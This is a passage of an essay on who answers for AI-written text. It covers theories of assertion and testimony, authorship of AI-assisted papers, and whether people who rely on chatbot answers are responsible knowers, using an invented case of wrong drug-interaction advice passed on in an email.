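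Other teams then reported that weakening belief in free will made people more aggressive, less helpful and less inclined to punish wrongdoers as retribution. Several attempts to repeat the key findings failed. One, by Monroe and colleagues in 2017, found no effect on moral behaviour, blame or punishment.

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Attempts to weaken belief in free will reduced it by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.51 in published experiments and 0.23 in unpublished ones. It was only 0.18 when the comparison group read something neutral rather than a defence of free will. The researchers found no evidence that these changes in belief affected attitudes or conduct.

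A little arithmetic shows why such effects are hard to find. Suppose that a change of one standard deviation in belief really does change conduct by 0.2 standard deviations. An experiment that shifts belief by 0.29 would then change conduct by:

0.29 × 0.2 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

Researchers would need about 4,700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The null results therefore don't rule out a small effect, but they suggest that a large effect from a single short text is unlikely.

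Even the change in belief may not last. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (Genschow, Protzko and Braem, 2026) found that people who had read a text against free will still reported weaker belief a week later. But the lasting effect disappeared in the final experiment, which kept participants from connecting the later questions with the earlier reading. Some participants in the earlier experiments may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

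Correlations between belief and conduct can also mislead. FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2023 study in which people who believed in free will were more willing to help others. According to its title, however, helping was better predicted by belief in dualism, the view that mind and body are separate. Research on LLMorphism could have the same problem, because Capraro expects people who believe in a non-material soul to reject the comparison with models. If people who accept the comparison also blame others less, their views about the soul might explain both.

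The free-will experiments are an imperfect precedent. They mostly used a short text or video, whereas LLMorphism would develop over years of daily use of AI, which might change people's beliefs more. They also mostly measured conduct, while agency-thinning is about which questions people think to ask. Still, anyone who predicts that a new view of the mind will weaken responsibility should explain why it would do so when a direct argument against free will apparently did not.

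### An experiment on LLMorphism and blame

Researchers would first need a questionnaire, and Capraro suggests four groups of beliefs that it might cover:

- Thought and speech consist of predicting the next word.
- Learning means extracting statistical patterns, and creativity means recombining them.
- People's explanations of their own behaviour are stories they make up afterwards.
- Reasoning aims at plausible output rather than truth.

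The questionnaire should also ask participants how well they think models reason and whether they believe in free will and dualism. Otherwise, the researchers could not distinguish LLMorphism from related views or find out whether a low opinion of models matters.

They could then randomly assign participants to read one of three sets of short articles over several weeks. One set would explain human thought as text generation, another would explain it as brain activity without mentioning language models, and the third would cover an unrelated topic. Later, in what looked like a separate study, participants would judge journalists who had printed false quotations. None of the journalists would have used AI, because participants' opinions about using AI could affect how much they blame someone. Some journalists would have ignored a warning that the quotation was doubtful, and others would have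 checked it against a convincing forgery.

Participants would first choose which facts about the case they wanted to know, then rate how much each journalist was to blame. Some facts would concern what the journalist knew and had promised, and others her workload and habits. The choice of facts would test Capraro's idea most directly, since he predicts that people will lose interest in reasons and commitments.

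The blame ratings would test whether negligence still mattered to participants:

weight given to negligence = blame for ignoring a warning − blame after a careful check

Articles that made people more lenient in general would lower both ratings and leave this difference about the same. Agency-thinning should shrink the difference, because carelessness would matter less to someone who saw both journalists as producing output from their inputs. If the articles about brain activity shrank it as much, the cause would be mechanical explanation in general rather than the comparison with language models. If the text-generation articles raised questionnaire scores but did not change either the choice of facts or the weight given to negligence in a sample of many thousands, talking about people as language models would probably be as harmless as talking about them letting off steam.

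## Who stands behind a sentence that a language model wrote?

Marta's father takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and his knee hurts. She asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen, and it answers in a clear paragraph that ibuprofen is safe for him. She pastes the paragraph into an email to her brother Paul, who looks after their father. The paragraph is wrong, because ibuprofen makes serious bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin.

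Marta and Paul are invented, but their problem is common. Paul takes the email as his sister's word. If he later asks why she told him that ibuprofen was safe, she may reply that ChatGPT wrote that. Whether this excuses her at all depends on who, if anyone, told Paul that ibuprofen was safe.

### What people undertake when they tell someone something

Philosophers use the word "assertion" for stating that something is so, which takes more than producing a sentence. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is true, but the speaker hasn't told anyone anything about Chad.

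On the commitment account, which the philosopher Robert Brandom has developed since the 1980s, what is missing is a commitment by the speaker. A person who asserts something commits herself to giving reasons for it if someone reasonably challenges it, and to withdrawing it if she has none.

She also gives others permission to repeat the claim and refer challenges back to her. If a nurse questions the ibuprofen, Paul can reply that Marta looked into it. That reply is good only if Marta can defend the claim herself or point to someone who can, such as a pharmacist. If she can do neither, everyone who repeats the claim is relying on a defence that nobody can give.

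Löhr emphasises in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the speaker owes this defence to particular people. If Marta emails Paul something false, she owes him an apology or an excuse, but she normally owes nothing to a stranger who reads the email over his shoulder.

The assurance view of testimony, which Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman each defended in 2005, concerns the listener's side of the same exchange. Marta can take her father's limp as evidence that his knee hurts, whether or not he wants her to notice it. When he tells her that it hurts, he gives her a different kind of reason to believe it. He takes responsibility for the truth of what he says, and she may rely on him because he does. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust.

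Critics reply that an eavesdropper who heard the father through a wall would have just as good a reason to believe him, even though he never invited the eavesdropper's trust. They may be right about belief. But if he had been pretending, only Marta could complain that he had misled her, so his assurance still makes him answerable to her.

### Nobody asserts it

The paragraph on Marta's screen may have been more like a thermometer reading. A reading of 39°C gives a parent good reason to think a child has a fever, but nobody has promised to defend it. If it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but no one has broken a promise.

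Schlangen (2025) argues that language models cannot assert anything, because only persons can assert and language models are not persons. On this view, chatbots produce only "loose talk", even when an exchange with one feels like a conversation. Anyone who agrees that only persons can assert, but thinks that language models also assert, has to accept that the models are persons.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater compare chatbots to a careless speaker rather than an instrument. They use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, unlike a liar, who keeps track of it in order to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think the word fits a program whose purpose is to produce humanlike text.

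These two comparisons lead to opposite advice for Marta, since a reading from a good instrument deserves belief and bullshit does not. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, suggest that which one fits depends on how the model was trained. A model trained only to continue text does not have the function of describing the world, but one also trained to give correct answers may have it, as a thermometer does. For a chatbot with that further training, the instrument is the better comparison even if the model is indifferent to truth, because a thermometer is too.

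Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's output has literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the answers to questions about the sentences depend less on the answers to questions about the system than people expect. On this view, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can be a true sentence of English even if a chatbot produced it.

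This fits Marta's case better, because a false sentence endangered her father, and a meaningless string of words can't be false. But her sentence could still be meaningful if nobody asserted it, just as the sentence about Chad was meaningful and true although nobody asserted it.

A bigger difficulty is that a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, can explain its output. If Marta had asked why ibuprofen was safe, she would have got reasons, and if she had objected, perhaps a retraction. Those who say that nobody asserts anything can reply that these would just be more readings from the same instrument. That reply is a little strained when the exchange goes on for an hour and the reasons are good. Still, the view describes Marta's mistake well. She relied on an instrument without knowing how accurate it was about drug interactions, and then passed its reading to Paul as advice.

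### Marta asserts it by sending it

In 2026 the Danish culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg on television that he had not written his own autobiography, because he had used AI while writing it. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, thinks that Stampe used the wrong test for authorship. Drawing on Roland Barthes and Michel Foucault, he argues that the author of a text is the person who can answer for it, even if that person is not its sole origin.

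Applied to the email, this makes Marta the one who told Paul that ibuprofen was safe. She put the sentence under her name and sent it to someone who would act on it. Where she got the words makes no difference, just as it makes none for the manager who approves an email that a secretary drafted. Nor does it matter whether the paragraph feels like hers. It does matter how she presents it:

| What Marta writes to Paul | What she undertakes to defend |
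|---|---|
| the answer, pasted without comment | that ibuprofen is safe for their father |
| "I've checked, and ibuprofen is fine" | that it is safe, and that she checked |
| "ChatGPT says ibuprofen is fine" | that the chatbot gave this answer, and probably that Paul can rely on it |
| "ChatGPT says ibuprofen is fine, but ask the pharmacist first" | only that the chatbot gave this answer |

Naming the chatbot therefore helps Marta less than she might hope. Paul is about to give their father a pill, and people don't usually forward medical advice to someone in his position unless they think it is worth following.

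Marta knows nothing about pharmacology, so she can't defend what she has asserted. This wouldn't matter if she had got the answer from a doctor, because she could send Paul's questions on to the doctor. Sending them on to the chatbot would help only if the chatbot could take responsibility for the answer, and on the view that Marta alone asserts the answer, it can't. So she gave Paul an assurance that neither she nor the chatbot can back up.

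Doctors who use AI are in a better position. Bjerre cites a 2026 randomised trial with 70 clinicians in which an AI second opinion raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82%. The doctors remained responsible and could judge the AI's opinion before adopting it.

Marta could still have made a commitment that she couldn't keep. People make promises they can't keep, and we blame them for making them. But this view explains only what happened after she pressed "send". Something had already misled her when she was alone with the chatbot and had not yet vouched for anything.

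### The company asserts it by offering the chatbot

If an employee makes an assertion by reading an announcement over an airport loudspeaker, why isn't it an assertion when a computer makes the same announcement? *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes this question from the debate about machine speech. A natural answer is that the airport asserts both, since a passenger who missed her flight because of either one would complain to the airport.

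Philip Nickel proposed a view like this in 2013. His example, as Williams and Bayne retell it, is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. When she asks for the flour, the request is her father's. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel later described a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department has endorsed in advance whatever the system sends out, so the fines are the department's own.

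Suppose Marta had put her question to a chatbot on the website of her father's hospital. The hospital would have been answering patients' questions in its own name. If she complained about the answer, it could hardly reply that the software wrote it. The company view seems right in this case, with the hospital as the company.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to treat this way. Nobody at the company that makes it had any view about Marta's father. The same product might give one user the answer that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and another the answer that it isn't, and it would be odd to say the company sincerely asserted both. Williams and Bayne similarly object that in ordinary chatbot conversations, it isn't clear whom the chatbot speaks for.

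They add a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Some spokespeople read out a script, and whoever wrote the script makes the assertion. Others choose their own words, which they can do only because they understand what their employer thinks and can themselves misrepresent it. A chatbot has no script, and if it is the second kind of spokesperson, it needs those abilities, which the company view was supposed not to require.

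Löhr accepts the company view for some exchanges. If a customer orders chocolate through an imagined future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But if Alexa tells her that the sun is shining and it isn't, Löhr thinks blaming Amazon would be inappropriate, because the product works as advertised, which includes making mistakes while it learns about its owner. He calls the result a "speech act responsibility gap", because the customer has received what looks like an assertion and nobody owes her a defence of it.

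The excuse about learning is much weaker for Marta's question. The chatbot didn't need to get to know her to give the standard warning about warfarin, and its maker could have tested for it. But her complaint would then be about a badly tested product, not about something the company told her. Similarly, a company that sells faulty thermometers wrongs its customers by selling them a bad product, not by telling each of them that their child is well. Courts may not need this distinction, since according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), a chatbot cannot count as a speaker in law, so either the user or the company is responsible for the harm its words cause.

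### The model asserts it, up to a point

Williams and Bayne think philosophers have been too quick to dismiss the model itself as an asserter, and they give three reasons to take it seriously as one. First, part of a chatbot's function is to inform people. Second, it seems to do different things with words, such as asking, warning and pretending, and we complain about a falsehood in an answer but not in a story we asked for. Third, it defends its claims, gives reasons, mostly avoids contradicting itself and retracts what it cannot support, as we expect asserters to do.

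The most interesting objection comes from Butlin and Viebahn, who hold that an asserter must be open to sanction. They set three conditions for this:

- Listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

They grant that chatbots meet the first condition, and that some may meet the second, because developers use people's ratings to train them. They deny that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot, since it has no interests. To show why this matters, they imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users report enough wrong readings by pressing a button. It responds to criticism, but we would not say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

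Williams and Bayne reply that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when you ask what she did today is doing more than making a noise, but she is not quite asserting that she went to the zoo. She only partly understands the words and the rules for using them, and she has little reputation to lose. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter and put chatbots in the same broad category, though with a different mix of strengths and weaknesses. The self-calibrating thermometer doesn't qualify because it can't defend a reading, switch between kinds of speech or represent what its readings are about.

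They also point to evidence from inside the models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity in two models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and vice versa. This suggests that something a little like belief influences what a model writes.

Models have become much better at giving and checking reasons since 2024, so this part of the case is stronger now. The part about having something to lose has hardly changed. If Paul questioned the chatbot himself, it might admit the mistake at once and explain the danger clearly. He would have a better answer, but the chatbot would lose nothing by admitting the mistake, and nothing would oblige it to give the next person the corrected version.

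The comparison with toddlers also leaves Paul's question open. When a toddler says something false that matters, we turn to the adults. If chatbots are proto-asserters in this sense, somebody else still has to answer for what they say.

Löhr goes further and argues that we should broaden our idea of responsibility to cover some chatbots. He thinks we can't describe conversations with chatbots without words such as "promise" and "assert", and that these words imply responsibility. But in everyday language, such words don't always imply it. People talk of a clock "saying" half past three without holding it responsible when it is slow.

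Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, offers a way to accommodate both views. Philosophers have several conceptions of assertion, and a machine's sentences satisfy them to different degrees, which would explain why people feel pulled both ways. A chatbot makes assertions if asserting is presenting something as true, but not if it is giving your word and having something to lose by breaking it, which is the sense that matters to Paul.

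In that sense, who asserts a sentence can change as it moves from one place to another. Nobody had vouched for the claim that ibuprofen was safe when it appeared on Marta's screen, although a company had offered her a tool that it expected her to rely on. The hospital would have vouched for the claim if it had appeared on the hospital's website, and Marta vouched for it when she emailed it to Paul.

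### When words cost the speaker nothing

If people read more and more sentences that nobody has vouched for, they may stop expecting anyone to. Deb Roy, an MIT professor who studies language and learning, argues in his Atlantic essay *Words Without Consequence* (2026) that chatbots gradually train us to accept "words without ownership and meaning without accountability". In a passage that MIT News quotes, he explains that social disapproval, legal penalties and lost reputation all require a lasting agent whose future can go worse because of what they said. A language model is not such an agent, so these penalties cannot affect it.

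This describes a private conversation with a chatbot well, but it fits less well once a person passes the words on. Rosenbaum lost events, money and part of his reputation over his false quotations, because he was a lasting agent who had put his name on them.

Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, worries more about text whose origin readers can't determine. Readers used to assume that a text came from a human mind, and they could usually find its author and criticise or sue them. Now a text may come from a person, from one of many models or from some mixture. Srivastava proposes to measure this uncertainty as "authorship entropy":

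H(A | T) = −Σ P(a | T) log₂ P(a | T)

Here T is the text, the sum runs over every candidate author *a*, and P(a | T) is the probability that *a* wrote T. If one candidate certainly wrote the text, the entropy is 0. If a person and a model are the only candidates and are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and with four equally likely candidates it is 2 bits.

The entropy measures doubt about who wrote a text, not about who vouches for it. An answer on ChatGPT's own page has an entropy of 0 because the reader knows a program wrote it, but nobody vouches for it. Marta's email might have an entropy of 1 bit for Paul, who can't tell whether she or a program wrote the paragraph, but he knows he can ask her about it.

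Srivastava's proposed remedy, "proof of interaction", addresses the problem more directly. Software would keep a tamper-proof record that a human had edited or approved a text, so that every published text could be traced to at least one person who could be asked about it. But the record could not show that the person had checked anything. The students who approved flawed suggestions because they were "worth adding" would have met this requirement.

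The paper itself is a small test of these ideas. Srivastava discloses that AI tools helped with the literature search, the proofreading and some of the code. At least two entries in the reference list give web addresses on a domain reserved for examples, and one lists its authors as "Anonymous Authors". A model may have invented these entries, or a person may have typed placeholders and forgotten to replace them. Either way, Srivastava signed the paper, so readers know who should explain the entries.

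Neither Roy nor Srivastava presents evidence that speech norms have weakened. In the one experiment in Srivastava's paper, Srivastava repeatedly trains an old model, GPT-2, on its own output and finds that its vocabulary drifts away from that of human text. This result has little to do with accountability. Srivastava also acknowledges that technical manuals and corporate reports rarely had a single author's voice behind them, and that much of the paper's framework is speculative.

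One of Srivastava's examples does show a loss that a signature can't repair. A judge reads a moving letter of remorse from a defendant. The letter matters to the judge partly for what the defendant commits to, and he can make that commitment by signing a letter that AI wrote. But such letters are also evidence of a defendant's state of mind, because writing one used to take some reflection. If a program can write one in seconds, the letter is much weaker evidence, however sincerely he signs it. Marta's email would lose less, because Paul wanted to know about ibuprofen, not his sister's feelings.

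### Can a company or a model sign a paper?

An author's name on a scientific paper gives the author credit and shows readers who vouches for the work. Most publishers don't allow AI to be listed as an author because it can't vouch for a paper. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals and says that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". The committee adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. The rule applies however much the AI contributed, even if it found an entire proof.

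A paper that OpenAI published in May 2026 was an unexpected test of the rule. One of the company's models had settled the Erdős unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points, among a given number in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. The paper's only listed author was "OpenAI". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses the case in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. When his co-blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that nobody should single out the people at the end of the process.

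Fortnow agrees with Bubeck about this paper. He compares it to the Higgs boson paper, which gives "ATLAS Collaboration" as its author but lists nearly three thousand people at the end. He thinks OpenAI should likewise name everyone who worked on the model and make at least one of them the contact for legal matters. But once a company releases a model, he regards it as a tool. He thinks an outsider who solved a problem with it, even with a single prompt, would have to disclose its role but would not have to include the company among the authors.

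Anthropic then announced its own disproof of Erdős's conjecture, and a reader of Fortnow's blog noted that "Claude" was now an author. The two companies' choices affect vouching differently. OpenAI is a legal entity that can answer questions, correct a paper and lose its reputation, so the committee's reasons don't obviously exclude it. Claude can answer questions about the proof, perhaps better than anyone, but it can't bear the consequences if the paper is wrong. Naming Claude may more accurately identify who found the argument, but readers who want someone to stand behind it will still turn to Anthropic.

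Some authorship rules exclude both language models and people who can't be identified. The Association for Computing Machinery, for example, requires every author to be "an identifiable human being", according to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) takes the same side. It grew out of a September 2025 conference and appeared on 2 June 2026, days after the argument about OpenAI's paper. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it and thousands of people have signed it. The declaration makes human authors exclusively responsible for the correctness of results and for citing earlier work properly, even when they used automated techniques. It also asks mathematicians not to credit automated systems, on the ground that AI may hide the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace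 it.

The demand about responsibility is easier to defend than the one about credit. Someone has to correct the paper if it is wrong, and a model can't be made to. But the person who takes on that responsibility doesn't necessarily deserve credit for finding the proof. If a mathematician signs as the sole author of an argument that a model found, readers know whom to ask about it but get a false impression of what she did. One signatory, the mathematician Geordie Williamson, supports much of the declaration but comments on its website that allowing only human authors is already unrealistic.

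Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would not list AI as an author or give human authors credit for its work. Guo would subtract from a human author's contribution everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. This leaves the essential human input, such as choosing the problem, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the mathematics. Vouching for the mathematics therefore earns credit, and its share of the credit grows as models do more of the other work.

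Who counts as an author is partly a matter of choice, and the Silicon Reckoner newsletter calls such decisions political. It notes that Foucault used mathematics as an example of a field where an author's name had become little more than a label for a theorem. If so, a paper could use separate labels for who or what found the argument, who checked it, and who will answer for it. This would help with Fortnow's most awkward case, in which a mathematician writes a paper by email with a student and discovers that the student was mostly passing her messages to ChatGPT and sending back the replies. Fortnow thinks the student's name should come off, but that it would feel strange to call the paper the mathematician's alone. With separate labels, she could vouch for the whole paper and credit ChatGPT with the parts it found.

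### A proof that needs nobody's word

Readers may hardly need anyone to vouch for a paper whose proofs a computer can check. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and run it through a proof assistant, a program that checks whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Anyone with a computer can repeat the check. If the program accepts the proof, it makes no difference to the theorem whether a professor, a company or a language model wrote it.

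In the assurance view's terms, the reader doesn't need the author's word because she has something better, the proof itself, and a small, well-tested program has checked all of it. She trusts a thermometer reading, by contrast, because the instrument has been right before.

The program establishes that a particular formal statement follows from the axioms, but it can't establish that this statement means the same as the sentence in the paper's introduction. The Leiden Declaration locates the difficulty in this translation between a computer's version of a concept and a human one. A definition can go wrong without anyone noticing, for example by describing something that cannot exist. Every claim about all such things is then true, so the program will correctly accept a proof from which we learn nothing.

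So somebody still has to assert that the formal theorem is the one people wanted, but that is much less to vouch for than a two-hundred-page proof. An expert can compare a few definitions with the usual ones in an afternoon, without having to trust the author.

The program doesn't help with other parts of a paper. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao announced a public project to revise a set of OpenAI's mathematical papers. Torres (2026) writes in *No. 031* that volunteers would deal with incomplete citations and unclear proofs. A correct proof can still fail to credit the people whose ideas it uses, or to help anyone understand why the theorem is true. The declaration's demand that human authors answer for correctness matters less once a program has checked the proof, but its demand about citations matters as much as before.

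In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) would extend something like this standard to public life. Jülich argues that a chatbot asked whether a cabinet secretary was seriously corrupt, for example, may answer yes or no only if it can supply a certificate, meaning grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise, it should answer "Undetermined".

The example also shows a limit to the comparison with mathematics. The citizen may accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable terms on a lease, and still ask why corruption counts as serious only above $500,000. No program can check whether that threshold is right, because somebody chose it. Jülich holds that the institutions that set the threshold, not the machine, must defend it.

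Marta's question was of this second kind. How much extra risk of bleeding makes a painkiller unsafe is partly a judgment, and somebody has to make it and stand by it. The leaflet in the ibuprofen packet was the nearest thing to a certificate. It contains advice for people who take blood thinners to ask a doctor or pharmacist first, and it has a manufacturer's name on it.

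## Can someone who relies on an AI answer be a responsible knower?

Suppose Marta had asked about paracetamol instead of ibuprofen. The chatbot would probably have answered that occasional paracetamol is usually safe with warfarin, which is true. As before, she would have read one clear paragraph, believed it and emailed it to Paul. Philosophers disagree about whether she would have known the answer this time, and about whether she would have done anything wrong.

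### The shipowner and the rented car

William Clifford's 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief* opens with a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence and talks himself into sincerely believing it is sound. The ship sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had.

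Clifford then changes the story so that the ship arrives safely. He argues that the owner is just as guilty, only "not found out". On his view, whether a belief is right or wrong to hold depends on how the person came by it, so Marta's email about paracetamol was no better than her email about ibuprofen.

The shipowner had doubts and suppressed them, whereas a clear answer may have kept Marta from having any. Clifford's rule covers them both, since he thinks it "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. He says that someone too busy to study the arguments should have no time to believe, either. But he does allow people to act on a probability without believing it, so Marta could have treated the answer as probably right but still in need of checking.

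Clifford's reason for being so strict anticipates the erosion thesis by well over a century. He argued that a single careless belief may do no harm, but it makes the believer a little more credulous. Her friends also learn that she doesn't much mind whether what they tell her is true. Clifford thought losing the habit of testing things was a greater danger to society than false belief. He offered no evidence for this prediction about behaviour.

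Lorraine Code's *Epistemic Responsibility* (2020, first published in 1987) gives the example of a North American who rents a car in Britain, drives on the right and causes an accident. A court won't excuse her for not knowing the rule, because anyone who drives has a responsibility to know it. Code finds the same responsibility in private life. We expect a friend to recognise when she is being told something in confidence, even if nobody says so.

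Unlike Clifford, who holds everyone to the same duty, Code thinks a person's duty depends on what they are doing and whom it affects. Koggel (2016), in *The Epistemological and the Moral/Political in Epistemic Responsibility*, points out that Code reads Kant's question "What can I know?" with the stress on "I", making the knower's circumstances part of the answer. If Marta had wondered about warfarin out of idle curiosity, she would have had little duty to get it right. She took on a greater duty when she advised the person who looks after her father.

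### Most knowledge is second-hand

Clifford's rule looks impossible to follow given how much we believe on trust. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists some beliefs he held without evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all.

Instead, Hardwig had good reasons to think that somebody else had good reasons for the belief. He grants that his trust in cancer researchers adds nothing to the evidence that smoking causes cancer, but he argues that his belief is still rational. If it weren't, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

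He concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on his symptoms and diagnoses himself has replaced his doctor's judgment with a worse one. If he asks a second doctor about the first, he then depends on both.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 it wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig leaves readers to decide whether a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps even fully understanding the claim, or whether only the group knows it.

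This is a good defence of trusting others, but it only partly applies to chatbots. Hardwig insists that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. If Marta asks a pharmacist, the chain ends in clinical studies. A correct chatbot answer may lead back to the same studies through the model's training text. But a chatbot can also invent a quotation that has no source, and it can look the same to the reader as a correct answer.

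Hardwig also allows lay people to refuse to defer to an expert they suspect of bias, lying or covering for a colleague. People have practice at spotting such motives, but much less practice dealing with software that produces false statements without any motive.

Hardwig calls someone an expert because of sustained inquiry, not because that person is always right. A model that answers Marta's question straight from its training has not inquired into it, while one that first searches the medical literature and compares what it finds has done something closer to inquiry. So the same product may deserve different amounts of trust depending on how it produced each answer.

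### Is a reliable source enough?

Reliabilists, most famously Alvin Goldman, think that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, just as people can remember what they had for breakfast without a theory of memory. *Beyond Tools* (Chen, 2025) gives the weather forecast as an everyday example of delegating the work of knowing. Few people could interpret the measurements, but the organisations and instruments behind the forecast are set up to make it accurate, and people sensibly plan around it. If a chatbot is reliable about common drug interactions, a reliabilist can say that Marta knew that paracetamol was safe.

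It is harder to say which process has to be reliable. We could describe what Marta did as asking a chatbot, as asking a particular model, or as asking that model about an old man's medicines, perhaps with web search switched off. Each description is accurate, but each might have a different error rate. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It is a difficulty for reliabilists in general, and it is worse when the process involves a chatbot, because a chatbot's accuracy varies a great deal from one kind of question to another.

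Laurence BonJour raised another objection by imagining a man who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think he has it. The man becomes convinced, correctly, that the president is in New York. Many people hesitate to say that he knows this, because from his own point of view it is just a hunch. Someone who believed a chatbot without any idea of its record would be much like him. Most users are better placed because they have seen chatbots get many things right. But the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that experience may teach people little without feedback.

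*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that what a model produces isn't knowledge, partly because models lack reflective control and make no commitment to a claim. Even if this is right, it doesn't settle what a reader can know. In a well-known philosophical example, a schoolteacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because the evidence supports it. Her pupils seem to gain knowledge from her that she lacks, since she doesn't believe what she teaches.

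Defenders of reflective knowledge ask for more than a true belief from a good source. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) borrows Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which is a reliable response to the world, and reflective knowledge, which also requires grasping the reasons for a claim and why the method behind it deserves trust. A person can accept a theorem about infinite numbers because mathematicians do, but she could question one of its axioms only if she followed the proof. Hila thinks this ability to examine the grounds of a belief explains why human knowledge keeps growing.

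Hila holds that each person must apply the highest standards within her own field and keep evaluating her sources outside it. On this view, no one has to understand everything. Commuters may cross a bridge without knowing any engineering, and the engineer may use equations that someone else derived.

Hila argues that *reliable* AI threatens this arrangement. People have a reason to learn a subject when they need to catch a chatbot's mistakes, and a reliable chatbot removes that reason. Even if the chatbot never gave them a false answer, many engineers could stop asking why their standards hold. Fewer people could then revise the standards or notice an error in them, and everyone else would have less reason to trust engineers.

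Hila reports no measurements, but the first step fits the mathematics records that Rismanchian and colleagues analysed, since students apparently did less of the work and learned less. Hila concedes that the trend might correct itself, because people would have new reasons to think for themselves if knowledge stopped growing.

Hila's premise that language models only pass on what people have already worked out is out of date, because AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before. This makes the worry about understanding more pressing, because if a model can find a correct proof before anyone has understood it, knowledge can grow without any growth in reflective knowledge.

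### Whose success is it?

Virtue epistemologists look at what the knower contributed. Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can hit the target, show skill, or hit the target *because* of the archer's skill. For Sosa, a belief counts as knowledge only when it is true because of the believer's skill. John Greco similarly treats knowledge as a success that we can credit to a person's abilities. This explains why knowing is better than guessing right, since success through ability is better than success by luck.

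In *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, Brogaard distinguishes virtue reliabilists from responsibilists. Reliabilists such as Sosa and Greco count good eyesight and a good memory as virtues. Responsibilists such as Code are more interested in character traits such as conscientiousness.

Jennifer Lackey argues in *Knowledge and Credit* that the credit view is false. Her main example is Morris, who has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult who passes, a stranger who knows the city well and gives him perfect directions. Morris now seems to know where the tower is, but his belief is true almost entirely because of the stranger's abilities.

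Defenders of the credit view can reply that Morris does deserve credit, or that he doesn't really know. Greco prefers the first reply, since a footballer who taps the ball into an empty net after a brilliant pass still gets credit for the goal. Wayne Riggs explores the second. Lackey examines several such replies and rejects them all.

One way to judge how much a person contributed to getting a right answer is to ask what she would have done if the AI had been wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers nearly as often as its right ones, so they deserve little credit for the right ones. In Ren's study, students who had to answer questions before deciding rejected more of the wrong recommendations, which suggests that they contributed more to their own success.

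But Morris would probably also have followed wrong directions from a confident stranger, and most of us still say he knows the way. If he does, the people in the experiments can't lack knowledge merely because they would have believed a wrong answer. The likelihood of a wrong answer seems to matter more. Strangers in Chicago rarely send visitors the wrong way, while Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers about half the time.

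*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Duncan Pritchard's comparison of a calculator to an insentient "testifier", which supplies an answer but may not show how it was reached. Pritchard argues that people can hand over a great deal to technology, but not humility, tenacity or conscientiousness, because these require a person's own motivation and effort. That seems right about character, since a device's accuracy cannot make Marta conscientious. But her father needs somebody to check his medicines more than he needs Marta to be conscientious, and a pharmacist can check them.

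### When the tool is part of the thinker

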